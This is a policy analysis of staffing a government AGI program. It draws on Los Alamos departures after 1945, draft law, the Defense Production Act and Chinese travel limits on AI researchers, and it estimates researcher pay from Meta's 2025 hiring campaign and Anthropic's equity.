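Technical work at Los Alamos almost stopped in the months after the war, according to the second volume of the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Truslow and Smith, 1961). Oppenheimer gave up the directorship in October 1945. His successor, Norris Bradbury, agreed to take the job for six months and planned for a staff about a third of its wartime size. All eight men who led the technical divisions at the end of the war left between November 1, 1945 and February 8, 1946. Enrico Fermi left on December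 31, Hans Bethe on January 2 and Robert Bacher on January 15.

| Date | What had changed | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1944 | Some scientists learned that Germany had given up | Rotblat left |
| May 1945 | Germany surrendered | Nearly everyone stayed, and more people came |
| July 1945 | The first test succeeded | The British scientists began to go home |
| August 1945 | Japan surrendered | Many civilians prepared to leave |
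| October 1945 | The Army had begun to release its soldiers | The Special Engineer Detachment still had 1,823 men |
| February 1946 | Universities and companies were hiring | The last of the eight division leaders left |
| June 1946 | The Army had released most wartime soldiers | The detachment was down to 403 men |

The Special Engineer Detachment, the unit of technically trained soldiers, therefore lost 78% of its men in eight months. Figures for the civilian scientists are less precise. According to Truslow and Smith, one project in 1946 occupied about 150 people, roughly an eighth of the laboratory's staff, which implies a total of about 1,200. The settlement's population can't be used to estimate how many people left, because it rose to about 10,000 in 1946, partly as civilians with families replaced soldiers who had lived in barracks.

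People left for ordinary reasons. Professors had posts to go back to. Young scientists who had spent their whole careers in government laboratories wanted to see what other jobs they could get now that the bomb had made physicists famous. *Nuclear testing continues*, a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, adds that many drafted men were anxious to finish their degrees. Universities rebuilding their departments offered large salaries. After a water shortage in the winter of 1945–46, people who already disliked living at Los Alamos lost patience.

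The laboratory had to compete for staff in a way it hadn't during the war. It waived the wage rules case by case and adopted a new salary scale in February 1946. It offered to help some soldiers get an early discharge if they stayed for at least six months as civilians. In May it announced that from September it would stop paying most people's fares home when they resigned, which made undecided staff choose whether to stay.

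### What had kept them

The staffing inequality from the start of the comparison can show how much these events reveal. For a scientist already at Los Alamos, let *G* be the pull of the German threat. Let *R* be everything else in favor of staying, minus the restrictions and the outside option. He stays as long as

*G* + *R* > 0.

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the German bomb was almost no motive at all. Those who were free to leave and stayed must have had other reasons that outweighed their reasons for leaving. But their staying doesn't show how much the German bomb had mattered to them before, because a physicist with such reasons would have stayed whether he had joined mainly out of fear of Germany or had never been moved by it. Rotblat's other reasons weighed in favor of leaving, and he had already left as soon as he was certain that Germany was not building a bomb.

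It also doesn't show that the German threat was unimportant when people joined, since fear of Germany could have brought a man to Los Alamos even if it had little to do with keeping him there. *R* had probably grown since 1943, because by 1945 a scientist had spent two years on a hard problem with colleagues he admired, and the answer was weeks away. One of Belfield's readers concludes that, in general, people who have invested heavily in a project are less likely to abandon it when its original reason disappears. Belfield agrees and thinks that stopping a crash program is probably harder than not starting one.

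August 1945 is much harder to interpret, because several parts of *R* changed at once. The war ended, the bomb was finished, the government lifted its controls on changing jobs, and outside offers improved sharply. Any of these could have caused people to leave, and we can't tell from the departures alone how much each contributed.

After the test, the work of building the bomb was largely done, but Japan did not surrender for another month. Departures during that month might show whether scientists had stayed to finish the bomb or to win the war. British scientists did start leaving shortly after the test, but their government had lent them to the project and may have wanted them back. A month is too short to draw any conclusion about the Americans.

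Better evidence comes from 1946, when the Navy and the Army exploded bombs among old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos supplied the bombs, which were the same type as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Truslow and Smith report that the tests were unpopular with scientists. Few cared about the weapons engineering, they write, and many doubted they would learn enough to justify the effort. The laboratory had to offer extra pay to get people to take part, though in 1945 scientists had worked long hours toward a bomb test without it. The war was one difference, but the Bikini tests also weren't going to settle a great scientific question, which fits what Rotblat heard about curiosity.

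The war with Japan seems to have mattered most to people with less interesting work. Truslow and Smith write that junior technicians and clerks, who often had the worst housing, were eager to go home once the "patriotic pressure" was off. Some scientists stayed after the war, even when they had better offers, because they thought the country needed the work, so a sense of national purpose could persist after both Germany and Japan were defeated.

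On balance, fear of Germany best explains why the project began and why some refugees joined it. Senior scientists could have found other posts, and the most likely reason they kept working through the summer of 1945 is that they wanted to finish the job. The continuing war gave them another reason to stay and left them with poor alternatives.

But some people who remained that summer may have put off the question of whether to stay. Only ten weeks separated the German surrender from the test, and they were the laboratory's busiest. Its main warehouse handled an average of 35 tons of goods a day in May and 54 in June. Soldiers could not resign, and young civilians who did risked the draft, so their presence in June 1945 is no evidence of what they wanted.

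The academic calendar, however, suggests that most of the division leaders had meant to see the project through. A professor who wanted to leave in May had the whole summer to arrange his return to teaching. Japan surrendered just as the academic year was starting, and Truslow and Smith explain that most professors on leave couldn't go straight back. Most of the division leaders still left in the middle of that year, though leaving before it began would have been more convenient. Wartime job controls complicate the comparison.

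### Disagreement in 1945

People who stayed on the project did not necessarily agree with what the government planned to do. Wellerstein argues that the project's purpose changed under cover of secrecy. The bomb had begun as a deterrent to a German one, but almost everyone in charge came to assume that the United States would use it first, against Japan, which had no bomb.

The Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded on June 1, 1945, that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago laboratory on these findings the next day, and *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity there. A committee under the physicist James Franck, a refugee from Germany, finished its report on June 11.

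Franck and colleagues anticipate being asked why scientists who had started the project should now object to using the bomb. They answer that they had hurried because they feared Germany would use such a weapon without moral restraint. A military censor blotted out the entire next sentence in the surviving original.

The rest of their case is mostly strategic. They doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary bombing had already largely destroyed its major cities. They expected a surprise attack to make other countries distrust any later American proposal to ban the weapon. They also predicted that rivals could catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the Allied nations. The United States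 could then use it on Japan if those nations and the American public approved, perhaps after giving Japan an ultimatum.

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. The Interim Committee reconsidered and reaffirmed its decision on June 21, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard. They recalled that the project's original aim had been defense against the Nazis, and asked that the country use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender and President Truman had personally made the decision. Belfield writes that James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

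The seven authors and 70 signers were a minority of the project's scientists. The protest was strongest at Chicago, which had already lost Fermi and a considerable group of others to Los Alamos and probably had more time to think. But the protesters had shared the fear of Germany, and one of them had done the most to raise the alarm in 1939. They had agreed with the government about Germany, but once Germany was defeated, they disagreed with it over whether to use the bomb on Japan and whether an arms race was now the greater danger.

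Neither document called on scientists to stop work. Franck and colleagues even wanted to delay revealing the bomb until America had completed a further stage of production, so a scientist could support the report and still help to build the weapon. If Holdren is right about Rotblat, nobody left in protest. Belfield thinks the scientists gave up their power too easily, since threatening to leave can change what a government does. A scientist who carried out that threat in the summer of 1945 would have lost a lot. A researcher at a frontier lab who disagrees with the government about the main danger has less to lose, because a competing lab may be ready to hire him.

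## Compelling researchers: American draft law and Chinese travel limits

A government could also try to use the law to stop researchers from leaving for a competing lab. In the United States, this would require a new act of Congress. Chinese officials already restrict foreign travel by leading AI researchers and executives, though press reports don't describe officials telling them where to work.

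### What it would take to draft AI researchers

The American president cannot currently draft anyone, because the authority to induct new draftees ended in 1973, when the United States adopted an all-volunteer military, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2020). The Selective Service System, the agency that runs the remaining standby system, has published the steps for a return to conscription. First, there would have to be an emergency too large for the Defense Department to handle with the people it can recruit and keep. Congress would then have to amend the Military Selective Service Act to let the president induct people.

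Young men must still register for the draft, and Roll Call (2025) puts the maximum penalty for not registering at five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. A December 2025 law makes registration automatic, and Military Times (2026) reported that this would begin in December 2026. The change should make the list more complete, but it gives the president no new power to call up anyone on it.

Even if Congress revived the draft, it would miss most of the people a state AGI program would recruit. Registration covers almost all men aged 18 through 25, but not women or men on valid nonimmigrant visas, according to VI Consortium's *Automatic Selective Service Registration to Begin in December 2026*. Many foreign researchers work or study on these temporary visas. The standby plan is to call men by lottery, starting with those who turn 20 that year. Few people have finished a doctorate by 25, let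 alone led the training of a large model.

Congress would therefore have to raise the age limit, include women and select people by skill. It has done something like this for doctors. In past wars, a special doctor draft had a higher age limit and fewer deferments, according to medicaldraft.info, a site that opposes reviving it. In 1987, after government auditors warned of a possibly severe wartime shortage of medical staff, Congress ordered the Selective Service System to prepare a standby plan for drafting health workers.

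California Healthline's *U.S. Selective Service Updates Contingency Plan for Draft of Health Care Workers* describes the plan as it stood in about 2004. About 3.4 million men and women aged 18 to 44 would register, and the agency would select 36,000 of them from 62 health care specialties. According to the Selective Service System's *Medical Draft in Standby Mode*, the plan would be used only in a national mobilization, and Congress and the president would have to enact it first. Garamone (2004), in *No Need for Medic Draft, Health Affairs Chief Says*, reported that William Winkenwerder, then the Pentagon's top health official, saw no need even for the planning.

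A similar plan for AI would be harder to write because AI researchers have no license. The government can use licenses to find doctors and nurses and to know roughly what each can do, but it could learn little from job titles at the AI labs about who knows how to train a frontier model.

A lottery also works better for an army that needs thousands of surgeons than for a laboratory that needs particular people. Suppose 10,000 people met the legal definition of an AI researcher and the government drafted 300 of them at random. Each would have a 3% chance of selection, so the draft would bring in about three of the 100 people the program most wanted. To get all 100, the government would have to draft the whole field or pick people by name. The wartime Army picked technical soldiers individually, but it did so within a mass draft of millions of men. Drafting a few hundred named civilians and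 no one else would be much harder to defend in Congress and in court.

The law would also have to specify where drafted researchers would work. The Congressional Research Service expects draftees to replace casualties, fill understrength units and staff new ones. The Army could presumably assign a drafted researcher to a laboratory, as it did with the Special Engineer Detachment, but the researcher would still be a soldier. Ordering civilians into civilian jobs would require a different kind of law. President Roosevelt asked for one in January 1944, but Congress never passed it, even during a total war.

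The most recent official review of the draft, *Inspired to Serve* (2020), did not favor conscripting specialists. It was the final report of the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, which Congress created. The commission wanted to keep the Selective Service System and extend registration to women, which Congress has not done. It recommended new voluntary ways to bring people with critical skills into service. According to Federal News Network, it also proposed a council to coordinate the government's response to skill shortages that endanger important missions.

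### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a defense contract and perform it before its other work. The DX rating that the U.S.-China commission requested for its AGI program comes from the system built on this law. But the president's power under this provision does not extend to employment contracts.

The government could therefore order a lab to put a federal project first, but it could not use this power to order an engineer to join the project or stay at the lab. The act's definition of a "person" includes individuals, so an order might cover a consultant who sells services as a one-person business, but it would not cover someone's work as an employee. The Pentagon likewise directed its 2026 threats over AI at the company Anthropic, not at its employees.

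This gap matters because a frontier lab relies heavily on its staff to perform a contract. If enough of them resigned, the lab would still be legally required to do the work but could no longer do it well.

### Chinese travel limits

China's travel restrictions began as advice. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States (Timsina, 2025). Officials feared that travelers would reveal secrets, or that a foreign government would detain them as bargaining chips. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, after returning, tell officials whom they had met. GZERO Media (2025) noted that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had issued warnings, but that there was no official ban.

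The Chinese lab DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention for its models when The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reported that employees who worked on them had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees. The Decoder could not establish how many of them the rule covered, or whether the company or the state imposed it.

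In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred two founders of the startup Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. Manus was founded in Beijing, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Officials summoned the two founders from Singapore, where they lived, to Beijing and questioned them about possible violations of investment rules before imposing the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. China blocked the sale in April. Beijing routinely bars people from leaving when they may face an investigation, according to Fortune (2026), so this case alone doesn't establish that China has a policy on AI researchers.

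Two months later, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring top AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad. Academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies had faced such limits for years. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that extending them to private AI firms was new, and that it was unclear whether seniority or role determined who needed approval.

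On September 28, Bloomberg reported that China had extended the travel limits again, to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. According to InternetUA's summary of the report, *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), these relatives now needed permission even for short trips, and officials planned to add more people over time. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) includes Bloomberg's caveats that this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family.

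| Date | Measure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Press reports of official warnings |
| 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | Press report; unclear who gave the order |
| March 2026 | Two Manus founders barred from leaving | Press report of an order against two people |
| May 2026 | Approval needed for top AI staff at private firms | Press report citing unnamed people |
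| September 15, 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Published regulation |
| Late September 2026 | Approval needed for some spouses and children | Press report citing unnamed people |
| October 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI-related technologies | Official proposal |

The published regulation is narrower than the press reported. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a citizen from leaving China if he has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, translated by Sinocism, 2026). The article limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no length for this one. Article 6 entitles the person to written reasons and a way to appeal, unless telling him could affect national security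 or a criminal investigation.

Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that a person's occupation or employer is not enough to justify an exit ban under this regulation, and that it creates no general system of exit approval. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg describes must have another basis. An older law lets central departments stop any citizen from leaving if they think the departure may endanger national security or interests. Employers may also hold passports under internal rules. Song and Guan distinguish that practice from a formal exit ban, but either can keep an engineer from travelling abroad.

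Requiring a violation may also protect researchers less than it seems to. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to review the cases of employees who plan to join a competitor abroad. An AI researcher who changes jobs takes along years of technical knowledge. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the October proposal would add large language models and AI agents to the controlled technologies. This could give officials more violations to find.

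China's internet regulator has tried to reassure the public that the rules are for people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official, told reporters that the rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis, BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reported. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian considers the categories vague and says outsiders will learn how far they reach only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

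### What each kind of compulsion takes away

Unlike the wartime draft, which steered young physicists toward war research, an exit ban does not steer anyone toward a particular job. A DeepSeek engineer who can't go abroad can still move to Alibaba, start a company or give up AI.

| Mechanism | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime draft with deferments | Civilian life outside essential work, for men of draft age | Any war laboratory that could get a deferment |
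| American draft under today's age limits | Civilian life, for some men up to 25 | Almost everything, for experienced researchers |
| New American draft by skill | Civilian AI work, except in exempt jobs | Leaving the field or the country before the law takes effect |
| Defense Production Act order | A lab's freedom to put other work first | The right of its staff to resign |
| Chinese exit ban | Jobs and travel abroad | Any employer in China |

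A draft by skill would come closest to the wartime arrangement if Congress exempted people who joined the state program. Researchers could then choose between the program and the Army, and most would probably choose the program. But frontier labs would argue that their own staff were essential to national security, and if officials exempted them too, the draft would give them no reason to leave for the government.

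Travel limits also affect people who are still free to leave. Bloomberg's September report, as InternetUA summarizes it, suggests that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate. If the limits apply only to people who have become important, ambitious students have a reason to leave before they do. The Manus case gives Chinese founders who already live abroad a reason not to return for meetings. According to Nusca, Damien Ma, director of the research center Carnegie China, has said that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

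### Whether compelled research works

Compulsion could return quickly in a severe crisis. Thirteen days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed a law that made men from 20 to 44 liable for military service. The plan for health workers shows that Congress will consider drafting people by occupation when it expects a shortage to cause deaths. Congress could plausibly pass a law covering AI researchers after a major attack or at the start of a war with China. Such a law seems much less likely if the reason for the program is a forecast about what AGI will do, because many of the researchers would dispute the forecast and some would say so publicly.

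People have done important technical work under compulsion. Los Alamos depended on the soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment, who could not resign. The Soviet Union went much further. Its secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he led the design of the successful Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner. The usual objection, that nobody can order a person to have a good idea, is therefore too absolute. But a manager can see only whether a researcher came to work and whether the code runs, not the experiment that he thought of and kept to himself.

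Both cases differ from a draft of AI researchers. The soldiers at Los Alamos mostly worked under senior scientists who had chosen to be there. Tupolev's jailers could offer him his freedom and threaten him with a labor camp, and a test flight would show whether his team had done its job. An American program could use neither the threat nor the reward, and it would need its most reluctant recruits for the work that is hardest to check. DeepSeek has continued to release models since the first reports about passports, but it is not a good test either, because its staff can still change employers within China.

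Conscripts can also affect the people around them. Suppose a program has 200 volunteers and drafts 100 more researchers, who do half as much as a volunteer would. Their work is worth that of 50 volunteers. If resentment, extra security checks and arguments about the draft reduce each volunteer's output by a fraction *d*, the program gains only if

200 × (1 − *d*) + 50 > 200,

which means that *d* must be below 25%. The figures are invented, but they show that conscription can help even when conscripts work badly, as long as the volunteers don't mind too much. Many of them probably would mind, since the draftees could be former colleagues who had refused to come.

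Security is a stronger objection, since protection from spies is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for expecting a government program. A program that forced researchers to join would give resentful people access to its secrets, and one of them could do more damage by copying a model than a hundred could by working slowly. The program could limit what conscripts see, but then it would lose much of the benefit of having them.

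Compulsion might therefore work for supporting engineering, or for making a lab's staff explain a training system to people who can check the explanation. It is a poor way to recruit the few researchers whose judgment would decide what the program tries next. To get them, a government that is not at war would have to offer them something they preferred to their current jobs.

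## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign and the price of AI researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta set out to build a new research team within months by offering other labs' staff far more than they were earning. A government AGI program that relied on people choosing to join would compete for many of the same researchers, so the campaign gives some idea of how well high pay attracts them and how much money a government would need.

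### The offers and the answers

Meta had fallen behind its rivals. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed, it kept postponing the largest of them, and it had not yet released a model that reasons step by step, according to Fortune (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, tried to buy startups, including Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. When they turned him down, he tried to hire individual researchers. He met recruits at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and he took soup to an OpenAI employee he wanted to hire. IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, adds that OpenAI then began taking soup to its own candidates.

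The sums became public in mid-June, when Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told employees that $100 million was the total pay of some new hires, not a bonus. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) cites a researcher Meta had just recruited, who also denied that anyone was getting such a bonus. Most of the other figures come from press reports that Meta has not confirmed.

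| Offer | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Altman's statement, which Meta disputes | Several OpenAI researchers joined, on terms that remain private |
| Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED report | Unclear who received it |
| $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang of Apple | Bloomberg report | He joined |
| $200 million to over $1 billion for staff of Thinking Machines Lab | WIRED report; Meta confirms only that it approached a few people | All declined that summer |
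| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch | Wall Street Journal report | He declined, then joined months later |
| $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, run by Alexandr Wang | Completed deal | Wang joined as chief AI officer |

On June 27, about ten days after Altman's boast, Meta signed four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, Fortune (2025) reported. Sternlicht (2025) concluded in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* that Altman had been at least partly wrong. On June 30 Zuckerberg sent his staff a memo naming 11 new recruits. Going by the careers it lists, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a startup that makes voice assistants.

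Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, at first looked like the exception. According to Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*, every researcher Meta approached there in the summer of 2025 said no. TechRepublic guessed in *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) that they stayed because of the company's mission. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Entrepreneur, that Tulloch, a co-founder, had turned down as much as $1.5 billion.

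Tulloch joined Meta before the end of the year. In January 2026 three more senior researchers, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, left for OpenAI. By April Meta had hired five of the startup's founding members, OpenAI three and xAI one, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). The Next Web gives the $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch's eventual move, but that may be the offer he had refused, and his actual terms are unknown.

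Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, each returned to OpenAI after less than a month, The Decoder (2025) reported. Zhao, one of the first four, reportedly threatened to leave as well. Gizmodo counted at least three resignations by researchers within two months of the new lab's launch. These researchers could still bargain after signing with Meta because they knew OpenAI wanted them.

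A year after the campaign began, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that frontier AI increasingly felt like a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had hired many able researchers and still wasn't one of the two leaders. A year is short, though, and training a leading model takes more than researchers, so this is weak evidence that the money was wasted. It does suggest that a government that hires famous researchers should not expect them to work as a team straight away.

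### The market by late 2026

Pay stayed high, and researchers kept changing employers. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) cites a count by the data firm People in AI, according to which Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 over a year, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. Researchers' median tenure in the same data was 0.8 years, although rapid hiring would lower that figure even if nobody left.

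Meta was probably the most famous bidder for AI researchers, but its research staff shrank by seven. Anthropic's growth could mean that researchers cared more about the work and the mission than about pay, or that they expected Anthropic's stock to make them richer than Meta's offers would. The second explanation has looked much stronger since November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading.

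Recruiters now describe money as the easy part of hiring. Matt Ward, who runs recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, works out which 50 people in the world can do a job and then pursues them. He holds daily meetings about a single sought-after candidate. The company once found an unusual stringed instrument for a candidate who had trained as a classical violinist, IT之家 reports. A government recruiter could give candidates similar attention at little cost, but Cursor provided the instrument on top of a competitive offer.

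In China, AI specialists change employers as fast, for less money. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet companies in a year, and that packages for elite specialists reached 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). ByteDance's main model team lost nearly 70 technical specialists, about 30 of them to Tencent. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that a few people at each lab earn more than 100 million yuan a year. It also quotes a recruiter who thinks only about 200 people in China can lead a large training effort.

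If he is right, hiring all 200 at 20 million yuan each would cost about $556 million a year. Axios claimed in 2025 that China can command its top talent to work on government projects. The travel limits show that officials can restrict these people, but Tencent still had to outbid ByteDance for them.

Companies that hire AI researchers pay for their knowledge as well as their labor. This includes what the Chinese industry calls recipes, meaning how large to make a model, how to mix its training data and which experiments have already failed. 华尔街见闻 adds that candidates sometimes reveal their team's methods as early as the job interview. A state program would gain such knowledge by hiring researchers but give it away when they left, which is one reason its planners would want to make leaving difficult.

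### Stock, and why leaving is expensive

A frontier-lab researcher usually earns a salary, stock, and perhaps a signing bonus. The stock is often the largest part and commonly takes one of two forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. Both normally vest, meaning the employee owns them only after working for a set period, often four years. Someone who resigns early loses whatever has not vested.

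Stock in a private company has a further drawback, because it has no public market. Salary arrives in cash every month, while the value of the stock is based on what investors paid in the latest funding round. Employees can turn the stock into cash only when an outsider buys it, either in a sale the company organizes for its staff or after the company lists on a stock exchange. If a larger company hires away the founders and leaves the rest of the startup behind, ordinary employees can end up with worthless options.

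Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and joined a lab with 120,000 restricted stock units, which vest evenly over four years. The shares were worth $50 each then, so the grant was worth $6 million. A year later they are worth $150. She already owns 30,000 shares, worth $4.5 million, and would lose the other 90,000 if she left. A new employer that wanted to match her income for the next three years would have to pay

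*w* + *np*/*T* = $500,000 + (90,000 × $150)/3 = $5 million a year,

where *w* is her salary, *n* the number of unvested shares, *p* the share price and *T* the years left. If the price dropped back to $50, $2 million a year would be enough. If it doubled to $300, it would take $9.5 million. The cost of hiring her depends mostly on the stock market, and no recruiter controls that.

Rich companies can pay a researcher for the stock she gives up by leaving, and Meta's offers did so, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's own stock grants often vested immediately. Immediate vesting makes an offer much more attractive, but it removes the usual financial reason to stay. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) lists faster vesting at Google and Meta among the advantages that newer labs struggle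 to match.

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied that price by the number of outstanding options and restricted stock units. The pool averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

An individual employee may have far more or less than that amount. The prospectus does not show how the awards are distributed, and the average ignores taxes and the $2.91 a share that option holders pay on average for their stock. The 1.03 billion restricted stock units are a better measure of the cost of leaving, because none had met its requirement for time worked when trading began. At $83 each, they were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. Assuming they vest over three more years, the average employee gives up more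 than $5 million for each year he leaves early. Leading researchers probably give up considerably more.

Anthropic employees can sell their shares only in stages because of a lock-up, the usual ban on early sales after a listing. Officers, directors other than the founders, and current and former employees and consultants could together sell up to about 315 million shares on the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the filing capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. More shares become available for sale on four dates between December 15 and February 2, and larger blocks follow each earnings report, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

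The lock-up delays when employees can sell their shares, but it does not give them a reason to stay, since those who resign normally keep their vested shares. The price can change a lot before the lock-up ends. The shares started trading at $111.50 and were at $88.30 by the end of the next day.

### What a research staff would cost

Many frontier-lab researchers would have to take a large pay cut to join a program that paid $1 million a year. At $5 million, the program would roughly replace the stock in the example. At $20 million, it could compete for well-known people, but not for anyone offered $300 million over four years ($75 million a year).

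The percentages in the table are shares of a hypothetical national AI project's annual budget of about $122 billion. The estimate comes from Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They assume that a national project would spend the same share of the economy as its predecessors did at their peak, which was 0.4% of American output for the Manhattan Project. They put Apollo at 0.8% by counting all of NASA's spending. That share would be $244 billion today, and using it as the budget would halve the percentages in the table.

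| Researchers | At $1 million each | At $5 million each | At $20 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0.5 billion (0.4%) | $2.5 billion (2.0%) | $10 billion (8.2%) |
| 1,000 | $1 billion (0.8%) | $5 billion (4.1%) | $20 billion (16.4%) |
| 3,000 | $3 billion (2.5%) | $15 billion (12.3%) | $60 billion (49.2%) |

Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers fall in or below the top row. Real pay would vary much more than it does in the table. If 20 stars cost $75 million each and 480 others cost $5 million each, the total would be $3.9 billion, or 3.2% of the smaller budget.

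Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power a national project could buy, but not what its staff would cost. Their main calculation sets aside a fifth of the money, or $24.4 billion out of $122 billion, for everything except hardware. Most of the payrolls in the table fit within that amount, although it would also have to cover electricity and buildings. Paying 1,000 people $5 million each would take about 4% of the total. The program would have to choose between people and chips only if it paid star salaries to a large staff.

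Researchers were far cheaper during the war. At the June 1945 rate, three years of Los Alamos salaries would have come to about 0.3% of the Manhattan Project's total cost. That is less than a tenth of the share that 1,000 researchers at $5 million each would take. A nuclear physicist in 1943 had no stock to give up, and no company was bidding for him to do the same work.

### Whether a government could win the bidding

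A state's budget could cover the researchers' pay at the rates in the table, but the table treats pay as fixed, and rivals would respond with higher offers. Anthropic (2026) announced that its listing and a simultaneous private share sale had raised $119.5 billion, nearly what Berg and Ho's smaller project would spend in a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company already had $131 billion on hand, though he puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

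A lab can use stock instead of cash to keep its staff. Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. If a government tried to hire 1,000 of its employees, Anthropic could give each of them another $5 million in stock. That would cost $5 billion and reduce other shareholders' stakes by less than half a percent.

Companies have good reasons to respond like this. 宁明亮Seerning argues that they base top researchers' pay more on what they would lose if a rival hired the person than on what the person produces. A failed training run can waste millions of dollars, so someone who prevents one is cheap at several million. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly called Meta's offers fairly cheap compared with the value a researcher can create. A lab that expected a state program to overtake it might pay even more to keep its people.

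Another difficulty is that unequal pay can cause resentment. Suppose 900 researchers would join for $5 million a year, but the last 100 want $20 million. Paying each person what they ask would cost $6.5 billion a year. If resentment forces the program to pay everyone the same, it would cost $20 billion, and each of the last 100 would effectively cost $155 million. Unequal pay caused trouble at Los Alamos, where salaries were far lower. Public salaries are also much harder to keep private than individual deals at companies.

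Salaries of $20 million are also harder to defend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compared the alleged $100 million bonus with the median pay of chief executives at S&P companies, which was $17.1 million in 2024. Every researcher in the program would earn more than that median, while the American president earns $400,000. Apple could easily have afforded to match Meta's offer to Pang but did not try. The offer was more than Apple paid any employee except its chief executive, Tim Cook. If a company as rich as Apple worries about its pay scale, a member of Congress would worry about voting for $20 million salaries. Federal pay limits, which are far lower, exist partly for this reason.

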